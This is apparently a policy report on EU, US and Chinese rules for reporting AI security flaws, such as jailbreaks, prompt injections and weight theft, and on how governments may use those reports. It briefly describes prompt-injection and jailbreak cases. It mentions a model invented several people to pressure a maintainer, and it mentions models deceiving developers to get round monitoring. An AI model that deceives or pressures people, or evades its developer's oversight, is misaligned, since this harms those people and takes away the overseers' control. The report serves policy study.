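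A developer that fears having its model taken off the market for weeks can quietly fix a serious jailbreak instead of reporting it, as long as nobody else finds it first. An investor such as Amazon also has a reason to stay silent, because a remark by its chief executive helped take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days.

A competitor, by contrast, could gain customers by reporting a jailbreak of a rival's model to the government before telling the rival, if officials may restrict the model within a day of hearing about the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and there is no sign that it meant to do this. Officials could remove most of this incentive by checking with the developer and testing competing models for the same flaw before acting on a report.

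## Reports that European Union and US state law requires

In the United States, a company that finds a flaw in its AI product can mostly choose whether to tell the government. Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells software or connected devices in the European Union has had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of its products. The EU's AI Act and a California law require reports specifically about AI, and a New York law will do so from January 2027, but these reports mostly concern serious harm.

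### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Most of its rules apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting rules took effect earlier and cover products already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). They apply to manufacturers inside and outside the EU, so an American developer that sells a coding tool in Spain has the same reporting duty as a Spanish one.

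Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it in a system without the owner's permission (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). A researcher's demonstration doesn't count, because the researcher isn't malicious. A company that receives a working attack through its bug bounty may therefore not have to report it.

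It can be hard to tell exploitation from probing. During the PHP leak of October 2026, the people handling the flaw disagreed about which they were seeing. For a company selling a product that contains PHP, the answer could determine whether the 24 hours had begun.

An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions. It is also severe if it puts, or could put, malicious code on the product or its users' systems. For example, if an intruder breaks into the server a company uses to send updates to its AI assistant, the company has to report the break-in even if the intruder hasn't yet tampered with an update. Brombach notes that a problem confined to a company's internal systems matters only if it could reach products in use.

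*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the maker of a final product must also report exploited flaws in other people's components once it confirms that its product is affected. MONAI Label, the image-labelling tool in which hackers' AI agents found a zero-day, is free and open-source. A company that had built it into hospital software sold in the EU might have had to report that flaw, though the tool's maintainers might not have had to. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the act calls stewards, have no reporting duty until 11 December 2027.

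A manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the article on fines applies only from December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty begins. Until then, compliance depends largely on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the authorities.

### How a report travels

Suppose an American company sells an AI coding tool throughout the EU and runs its product security from Dublin. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, it learns that criminals hid instructions in a public code library, and that its tool followed those instructions and sent customers' private code to a stranger.

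The company has until nine on Tuesday to send an early warning. The warning can be brief, and NCSC Ireland tells companies not to delay it to finish a technical analysis. By nine on Thursday the company must send a fuller notification that describes the product, the general nature of the attack and the measures users can take. It should also indicate how sensitive the information is. A final report is due within 14 days once a fix or workaround is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

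The reporting rules set no deadline for the fix, so a company that needs six months to produce one can delay its final report by six months. A filter that only makes prompt injections rarer might count as a mitigating measure and start the 14-day period, but the act doesn't specify how effective a measure must be to count.

The company files all three reports through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Markovic (2026) describes the procedure in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. An employee logs in, fills in a web form and picks the national CSIRT that should receive the report first, generally the one in the country where the company makes most of its product security decisions. For this company, that country is Ireland. If the employee picks the wrong country, the report may be invalid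 and the company has to submit it again. A company with no establishment in the EU uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, the country of its importer, its distributor or most of its users.

ENISA normally receives the report at the same time as the Irish CSIRT. The Irish CSIRT then forwards it without delay to the CSIRT of every other member state where the product is available, which could be all of them for software sold online. The company must also tell affected users, and a CSIRT can do so if the company is too slow. After a fix is out, ENISA can add the flaw to the European Vulnerability Database.

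CSIRTs also have to give national market regulators any part of the report they need for their work, and those regulators can eventually restrict the product's sale. The 2015 American sharing law is meant to prevent regulators from using a company's report in this way. The European act protects companies more narrowly, by providing that filing a report does not in itself increase their liability.

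Competitors receive no reports through this route. If the same hidden instructions work on three other companies' coding tools, those companies will find out only if a CSIRT's staff realise that the flaw may affect other tools and decide to warn them.

### When onward sharing can wait

In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT that first receives a report may, for cybersecurity reasons, delay sharing it with other countries for as long as strictly necessary. One possible reason is that the flaw is already part of a coordinated disclosure. The CSIRT must tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to share the report. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the Commission adopted a separate regulation on 11 December 2025 to specify the acceptable reasons.

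A stricter procedure limits what ENISA itself sees. The manufacturer can invoke it in three situations:

- Attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country of the CSIRT receiving the report, as far as anyone knows.
- Sharing the report would probably reveal information contrary to that country's essential interests.
- Sharing it would create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that the manufacturer has raised security concerns. If ENISA's staff suspect a danger to the whole EU market, they can recommend that the CSIRT share the full report, but they can't order it to.

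*ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, correctly stresses that only the authority can delay a report's distribution and that the manufacturer must meet its own deadlines regardless. Manufacturers still have some influence, because they can ask for a delay and their description of the danger may be the only information the CSIRT has.

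### The platform's first three months

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September, the day the duty began. The platform was not yet running at the end of June, and ENISA published its address only the day before the launch. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, reported that same day in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that only three in ten companies were prepared.

At first, companies had to type their reports into the platform's website because their own software couldn't submit them. The platform also didn't accept voluntary reports of flaws that nobody had exploited, though ENISA plans to add these. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November.

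There seems to be no public count of reports so far. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the German government's first assessment was that the reporting processes were running but testing bodies and capacity still needed work. Even if a count were published, a low number for the first months could mean that attackers exploit few flaws, or that seven in ten companies weren't ready to notice attacks.

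### Which AI systems the act covers

The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. The consultancy Thomas Murray points out that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. How the act applies to AI depends on how people access the model.

An AI coding tool that customers install is the clearest case. As a software product, it falls under Article 3(1), which also covers a product's "remote data processing". According to a summary by the compliance firm Sorena, Article 3(2) defines this as processing at a distance by software for which the manufacturer is responsible, and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A coding tool can do little without its model, so if one company makes both, a flaw in the model on its servers also counts as a flaw in the product.

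How the act applies is less clear when the tool's maker rents a model from another company, as many do. Because the other company designed the model, it may not qualify as the tool's remote processing. It could instead count as a third-party component, and the tool's maker would then still have to report an exploited flaw in it. But the act's rules on components fit a library that a company copies into its program better than a service that it calls over the internet.

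A chatbot available only through a website is probably outside the act. The Commission's guidance distinguishes software products from services provided only remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Recital 12 of the act also excludes websites that don't support the functions of a product. In July 2025, the industry body DIGITALEUROPE had complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that manufacturers didn't know how far the act applied to cloud services.

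Few big chatbots are available only on the web, however. Recital 11 gives the example of a mobile app that needs its manufacturer's online service to work, and the phone apps for ChatGPT and Claude closely fit this description. A company with an app could therefore have to report a flaw on its servers that a rival without an app would not. If attackers had used the flaw only through the website, lawyers could argue over whether the company had to report it.

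Downloadable models are the hardest to classify. Article 3(4) defines software as computer code, and a file of weights arguably isn't code. NVIDIA makes a similar argument about CVE numbers. A company that sells a model together with the program that runs it is selling a product, but a company that publishes only the weights can reasonably argue that it isn't.

It might also rely on the act's exemption for free and open-source software that its makers don't earn money from. But many developers of open-weight models sell hosted access to the same models, and some attach licence conditions that may keep the models from counting as open-source.

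### Can a jailbreak be actively exploited?

The European definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include at least some jailbreaks. It covers any weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat partly by its effects on users "and other persons", not just on computers. One of the act's recitals mentions "adversarial attacks" among the vulnerabilities specific to AI. A company would find it harder in the EU than in the United States to argue that a jailbreak isn't a security issue if it endangers only the public.

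If a jailbreak does count, the test for exploitation leads to strange results. When a criminal jailbreaks a hosted assistant to write malware, a malicious actor is using the developer's system in a way the developer forbids, so the developer might owe a report within 24 hours. Large developers see people misuse jailbreaks all the time, and lawmakers probably didn't want a notification about every new wording. If the criminal instead downloads an open-weight model and jailbreaks it on a home computer, the criminal owns that system and has given permission, so on a literal reading the jailbreak isn't exploitation.

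Prompt injections raise fewer of these problems, because the attacker usually had no permission to use the victim's data or computer. The act will likely lead to reports of stolen emails and hijacked coding agents well before reports of dangerous answers.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own reporting duties, which apply when harm occurs. It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

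Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

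"Without undue delay" is vague, so the code of practice for general-purpose models, which experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets time limits. Each limit starts when a developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
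| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55, but they can propose their own way of doing so.

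The code goes further than the act in two ways relevant to flaws. Signatories must report the theft of a model's weights even if it hasn't yet hurt anyone. They must also file a risk report on each model with the AI Office, and update it if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might do that. The AI Office could then learn of a flaw before anyone exploits it, but through a revision to a long document rather than a separate warning.

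For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure. An applicant who gets a CV to the top of the list by hiding instructions in it (a prompt injection) probably hasn't caused a serious incident, but a flaw that makes the system illegally reject people because of their ethnicity probably has.

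EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems. Providers of stand-alone systems like the hiring tool have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and makers of regulated products with built-in AI have until 2 August 2028. The reporting duty will probably have little effect before those dates, since it applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

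### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

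Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, for instance through help with a biological weapon.
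- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone comes to harm, and it concerns the model's behaviour more than a weakness that an attacker could use. California's definition of it is also narrow. In UK AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, but the definition probably wouldn't cover this because the model was deceiving the maintainer, not Anthropic.

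California's law covers how reports are handled in more detail than what must be reported. Members of the public can also file reports, so someone who finds a flaw doesn't have to go through the developer. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state office may pass them to the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports. The largest developers also send it regular summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A serious unexploited flaw could appear in those summaries if the developer thought it worth including.

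New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more flaws. Its definition of a safety incident included a "critical failure" of a developer's technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have met that test before anyone used it. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. This spares developers from working with two definitions but removes the part most useful for preventing attacks.

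### What happens to flaws that nobody has exploited

A few cases show where the duties begin, assuming that the product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and the model is large enough for the AI laws to apply.

| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act and its code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers show that an assistant can leak users' emails, but find no sign of attackers | No report | No report | No report |
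| Criminals use the same flaw to steal emails | Early warning within 24 hours | Possibly, depending on the harm | No report |
| A tester finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons | No report | Perhaps an updated risk report | No report |
| Thieves copy a model's weights but harm nobody | Only if the theft endangers a product's security | Report within 5 days | No report |

ShadowLeak belongs in the first row, since Radware had seen no attackers using it. The two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would not have been reportable either. These are some of the best-known AI flaws of the past two years, and their finders and developers could have withheld them all from every government without breaking these laws.

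Lawmakers had good reasons to start with flaws that have been exploited or caused harm. Developers receive far more reports than they could usefully pass on, many of them trivial, and CSIRTs would struggle to read them all. If a flaw has been exploited, it is at least clear that somebody can use it. But a developer can only report an attack that it notices, so a company that keeps poor records of how people use its model will discover fewer attacks, and have fewer duties, than one that watches closely. Open-weight developers usually can't see how people use their models at all.

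The laws also tend to require reports too late to help other developers. By the time criminals are stealing emails through one company's assistant, they may have tried the same attack on every other company's. Voluntary reports could partly make up for this once ENISA's platform accepts them, though companies have the same reasons to stay quiet in Europe as in the United States.

### Unpatched flaws in many government hands

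In October 2023, before the Cyber Resilience Act became law, dozens of security experts signed an open letter opposing its requirement that companies tell governments about exploited flaws within 24 hours. They included Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A company can rarely fix a flaw that quickly, so the signatories warned that officials across Europe would accumulate descriptions of unfixed flaws. Intelligence agencies might use these descriptions, thieves might steal them, and researchers might hesitate to report flaws to companies that would have to tell the state.

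The experts wanted lawmakers either to drop the duty or to let companies wait until they had a fix. They also asked for a ban on using the reports for spying. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and did not put such a ban in the articles on reporting, but the final act addresses some of the criticism. It exempts flaws found through good-faith research and requires little technical detail in the early warning. The Commission first proposed sending reports to ENISA. The final version instead puts a national CSIRT in charge of passing them on and lets it wait when sharing would be dangerous.

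Delaying could make a leak much less likely. Suppose again that each organisation holding a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any week. If all 27 national CSIRTs and ENISA hold a usable description of a flaw for the ten weeks it takes to fix, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999^280, or about 24%. If only the first CSIRT holds it for that time, the chance is about 1%. The real figures may be much lower and surely vary between offices, but the comparison suggests that a CSIRT should be fairly willing to delay when a fix is weeks away and users can do nothing in the meantime.

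Supporters of the duty can answer that the flaw is not much of a secret, since at least one attacker already has it. This is convincing when criminals are using the flaw widely, but less so when a single spy agency is using it quietly against a few targets, because a leak would then give it to everyone else. Still, the risk from a leak is much smaller than under China's 48-hour rule, which also covers flaws that nobody has exploited.

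For hosted AI models, the danger that a leaked report will help attackers often passes quickly. If a company fixes a flaw as fast as OpenAI did in ChatGPT Agent, its 72-hour notification will contain little that an attacker could still use. But a detailed report about an exploited backdoor in an open-weight model would remain useful to an attacker for as long as people ran the old copies.

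## China's reporting rule and conflicts between national laws

China requires companies to report security flaws much earlier than European authorities do. Since 1 September 2021, companies that sell software or hardware in China have had to report security vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of learning of them, even if nobody has exploited them. A German software company with Chinese customers may therefore have to tell MIIT about an unfixed flaw that it doesn't have to report to anyone in Germany.

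### Who has to report, and what

MIIT issued the rule with China's internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among current Chinese law. The rule treats three groups differently, as Duan and Xie explain in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021).

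Providers of "network products", which include both hardware and software, have the most duties. They must keep a channel open for reports, check and fix the flaws they learn of, and report each one to MIIT within two days. If a flaw is in another supplier's component, they must tell that supplier. They must also tell customers who need to install a fix.

Network operators, who run systems and online services, must accept reports and fix flaws, but Duan and Xie don't list the two-day filing among the operators' duties. The rule only encourages outsiders who find a flaw to tell the provider and the government.

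According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a filing gives the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and reach. The list doesn't include a working attack, but for a jailbreak this makes little difference, because an accurate description of the method may be all an attacker needs.

Filings go to an MIIT platform called the NVDB. Its operators pass each one to a notification centre at the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team.

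In practice, outside finders have less choice than the word "encourages" suggests. A finder who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the provider, which then has two days to tell MIIT. The main exception is when the provider does no business in China.

Under the 2021 rule, a provider that refused to comply, or whose failure to comply had serious consequences, faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). The amounts may have changed since China's legislature amended the underlying Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025). For a large company, the fine matters far less than the risk of losing Chinese customers.

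### What finders may not publish or send abroad

Finders may not publish a flaw before the provider has acted, unless they first assess the flaw with the provider and report it to MIIT and the police ministry. They must publish the remedy with the flaw, and may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made for attacks. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish.

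Some of China's rule is ordinary coordinated disclosure. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019) asked MIIT to follow the ISO standards more closely. Like those standards, the final rule requires open reporting channels and puts the fix before the announcement. But the ISO standards don't require anyone to tell a government about a flaw.

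China's rule bars finders from publishing details of flaws in systems that network operators are currently using, a restriction that could matter more for AI than for other software. A chatbot on a company's servers seems to fit that description for as long as the company runs it. A researcher in Shanghai might therefore never be allowed to publish a jailbreak of a hosted Chinese model, even after the developer had blocked it.

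Finders also may not give undisclosed information about a flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's provider. Schneier (2021) wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that this rule "just blocks the cyber-arms trade" and leaves researchers free to tell foreign companies about flaws in their products.

Schneier was right about a flaw in one company's product, but the restriction does more harm when a flaw affects many companies' products. A Chinese researcher who found a jailbreak like Inception could write separately to each of the eight affected companies, because each is the provider of its own product. But the researcher could not ask CERT/CC to coordinate the case, submit the jailbreak to the AI Vulnerability Database, or use the FLARE-AI tool to send it to a foreign agency.

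### Two Chinese databases for AI flaws

MIIT's platform has separate branches for industrial equipment, mobile apps, connected vehicles and other products. One branch, CAIVD, is for flaws in AI products.

Outsiders can learn little from the platform. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the platform published no vulnerabilities at the time. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number could use it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. If CAIVD works the same way, a foreign developer whose system has a flaw reported there will learn of it from the report only if somebody decides to tell them.

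In April 2026 China started a second database of AI flaws, AIVD. It is part of CNNVD, a general vulnerability database overseen by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In September CNNVD named the first companies to support AIVD, including Venustech (Sina, *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位*, 2026) and 360 (Sina Finance, *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位*, 2026). In its announcement, Venustech describes its work as submitting and verifying AI flaws, analysing them routinely and helping in emergencies.

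CNNVD sets quotas for the companies that support its general database. In 2023, a company in the top tier had to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. It is unclear whether AIVD also has quotas, but its supporting companies find and submit flaws as part of their role, so an AI flaw could reach the intelligence ministry even if the two-day rule didn't apply to it.

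The two-day rule may well not apply to some AI flaws. A company that offers a model or an app for download is probably a provider, because it supplies software. One that only runs a chatbot on its own servers looks more like a network operator, which has to fix flaws but not report them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar distinction, which is also awkward. It is also uncertain in China, as everywhere else, whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability.

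In its 2025 reply to CERT/CC, DeepSeek called Inception "a traditional jailbreak attack" and did not agree that it was a vulnerability in its products. Because DeepSeek publishes model weights and an app, agreeing might have required it to describe the jailbreak to the Chinese government within two days, even though the jailbreak also worked on seven other companies' services. DeepSeek's description avoided the question of whether it had to report. Nothing shows that this was its reason for the description, and the company may simply have meant what it wrote.

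### The OpenClaw notices

Chinese agencies' public warnings in 2026 about OpenClaw are the best evidence of how they handle an AI product. OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that operates a computer on its user's behalf. It became very popular in China, where the big cloud platforms offered one-click installation. On 10 March, CNCERT warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). According to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026), the alert listed the theft of login details, accidental deletion of data and malicious plugins among the dangers, and noted that several medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities were already public.

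MIIT also warned about OpenClaw after finding people running it with inadequate security settings (StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*). A state research centre for industrial security wrote a separate notice for factories, which Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* reproduces. The centre's first concern was that an agent with high privileges on an engineer's workstation might ignore the operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong commands, which could stop a production line or wreck equipment. This can happen without an attacker, so the warning covered AI flaws in the broad sense, not only vulnerabilities. On 2 April CNNVD reported a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026).

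These notices are much like those that agencies elsewhere publish. Around the same time, Western Australia's government issued an alert, WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), about a flaw that let a malicious website take over a developer's agent. The alert listed six CVE numbers and identified versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) passed CNCERT's advice on to Thai readers six days after it appeared. Chinese warnings about AI products can therefore be useful abroad. But the vulnerabilities CNCERT mentioned were already public when it published, and foreign governments' worries about the Chinese system concern the period before vulnerabilities become public.

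### Do the reports reach hackers?

Cary and Del Rosso make the most detailed case that they do, but the evidence is weaker for the later steps of their argument.

The rule requires MIIT to share its reports with CNCERT and the police ministry. CNCERT runs its own vulnerability database, CNVD, and distributes data from it to "technology collaboration organisations" so that they can protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that the list of these organisations included the Beijing office of the intelligence ministry's 13th Bureau; Topsec, a Chinese military contractor that investigators had connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches "attack and defense". They also obtained membership lists for MIIT's branches, and found that 48 of the 103 companies listed also supplied the intelligence ministry's database.

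That evidence shows that reports could reach hackers, but not which reports, if any, actually do. Cary and Del Rosso could not see inside MIIT's platform, and they acknowledge that they couldn't confirm whether security companies get every report. They argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" not to use the reports they receive, which is reasonable but unproven.

The main evidence cited that Chinese state hackers use flaws reported under the rule is Microsoft's 2022 finding that they were using more zero-days, probably because of the rule. The rule had been in force for only about a year, and the rise could have had other causes, such as more skilled hackers or better detection. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that fears about the rule had "likely been realised", but it based this on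 the same Microsoft report and adds no new evidence.

The case against CNNVD, the intelligence ministry's database, is stronger. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future compared publication dates and found signs that CNNVD was holding back critical vulnerabilities that hackers were using. CNNVD then removed its historical data from its website. In *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the USCC, a US congressional commission, stated outright that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. But CNNVD had collected flaws this way for years before the 2021 rule. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that its 151 supporting companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, based on the companies' minimum quotas rather than a count of submissions.

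Some independent evidence comes from leaked chats at the Chinese security firm i-Soon, in which employees mentioned a request to the police ministry for zero-days that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the leaked files, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The request suggests that people at i-Soon expected the ministry to have the contest's flaws, though the ministry would have received them separately from the two-day filings.

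Publication records are harder to interpret. CNVD's branch for industrial control systems published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT had been telling manufacturers about such flaws, the flaws should have reappeared in CNVD once the fixes were out. At least one foreign company told them that it was filing its own flaws with MIIT, got nothing back and was receiving fewer reports from China than before. One company is weak evidence, but if MIIT is not passing on reports, this would hurt foreign AI developers as much as anyone.

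In *Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards matched both Chinese databases against the CVE list and found about 1,400 Chinese entries published before the corresponding CVE record, typically by around three months. CNVD has had no such early entries since late 2021, just after the rule took effect. The simplest explanation is that its staff now wait for a patch, as the rule requires. Edwards also found that the early entries tended to have low or unknown severity. A policy of holding back serious flaws would explain this, but the pattern would fit equally well with his own explanation, that the databases copy severity scores from Western sources and have nothing to copy when they publish first.

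Chinese intelligence has very likely used flaws submitted to CNNVD, and it plausibly gets some of those filed under the 2021 rule. None of the evidence for this concerns AI flaws. But a foreign company deciding whether to share a flaw with a Chinese company can't wait for better evidence, and will probably assume that Chinese intelligence will get the flaw.

### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials describe the system as defensive. The purpose stated in the rule's first article is to prevent cybersecurity risks by regulating how people find, report, fix and publish flaws. The declared tasks of MIIT's platform are to help assess flaws and to press providers to fix and announce them. In November 2026, MIIT's platform and 18 commercial and volunteer platforms that collect flaws signed a voluntary code covering everything from registering users to publishing flaws. Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约*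 (2026) reports that the signatories presented the platforms as a link between researchers and providers and wanted an orderly, lively channel for reporting flaws.

Cary and Del Rosso see some merit in the defensive argument. Security companies that can read the filings can write rules to detect an attack before there is a patch, which protects more than just the customers of the company that spotted it first. But Cary and Del Rosso doubt that this is the whole purpose, because vendors took an average of only about nine days to patch in 2018–19, which leaves defenders little time to use the information. Attackers have little time too, although they need to succeed only once before the patch.

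Chinese officials also worry about American AI models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and wrote that some countries can now discover vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. American companies know of thousands of unfixed flaws and have promised their government early access to their models, so Chinese officials probably view them much as US officials view MIIT's platform.

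### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

The rule's first big test came within three months. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it. Log4j is a free, very widely used component that programs use to record events. The flaw, one of the most serious ever found, let attackers run their own code on a server by getting the server to record a short piece of text. The engineer's report followed the standards of coordinated disclosure.

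MIIT learned of the flaw about two weeks later from someone else. In December it suspended Alibaba Cloud from its partnership with the ministry's platform for six months. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was and promised to improve its reporting.

Alibaba Cloud was not Log4j's provider, and the rule only encourages other finders to report flaws. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that companies must also report flaws in other people's software. A narrower explanation is that Alibaba Cloud's own products probably contained Log4j, which would have made it a provider of affected products with two days to report. The ministry also didn't need to prove a breach of the rule to suspend a partner.

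Whichever explanation is right, when a Chinese AI company finds a flaw in an American agent framework, its lawyers will now want it to tell MIIT at about the same time as it tells the maintainers, particularly if its own products use the framework. The maintainers should assume that the Chinese government may already have any report they receive from such a company.

Chinese companies still report flaws abroad. The AI company Z.ai keeps an online list of the flaws it has found in other people's software, Z.ai Security's *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"). It had 2,436 entries, of which 53 were public. The public entries included flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and the engine of Apple's Safari browser, and most of those on the ledger's front page had both a CVE number and a CNNVD number. The other 2,383 raise the same worry as Anthropic's much longer list of unfixed flaws, but Chinese law and the Alibaba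 case also put pressure on Z.ai to share them with the state.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft gives selected security companies advance notice of flaws it is about to patch, so they can prepare to detect attacks. Companies from many countries take part, and in 2025 they included more than a dozen from China.

In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. The attacks began about a day before Microsoft released its first patches, and the timing suggested a leak from the early-warning programme. Microsoft investigated but never publicly established that a participant was responsible.

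Microsoft then changed the programme for companies in countries, such as China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments. These companies no longer receive code demonstrating the flaw, only a more general written description at the same time as the patch.

One strength of the change is that Microsoft's criterion is a country's law, not the nationality of a company or its staff, so a participant loses early notice because of what it may have to disclose, without being accused of anything. However, Chinese customers of the affected companies now get protection later than customers elsewhere. If the leak came from a participant outside China, the change also did nothing to prevent another.

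AI developers could copy this arrangement. A coordinator with a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models could tell nine of them immediately and give the Chinese developer a general description on the day of publication. But the Chinese developer would then start work on a fix only when the public learned of the flaw. Early figures from CERT/CC's 2025 case suggest that a less severe option would be to send DeepSeek the prompt after the others have had a few weeks to respond.

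### Barriers on the American side

China's rule is only part of the reason that security flaws aren't reported across the Pacific. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control "intrusion software" and the technology for developing it. The wording was so broad that a researcher might have needed a licence to email a foreign vendor an explanation of how to exploit its product. After years of complaints, the members agreed in 2017 to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and cyber incident response, and the United States put its version into force in March 2022.

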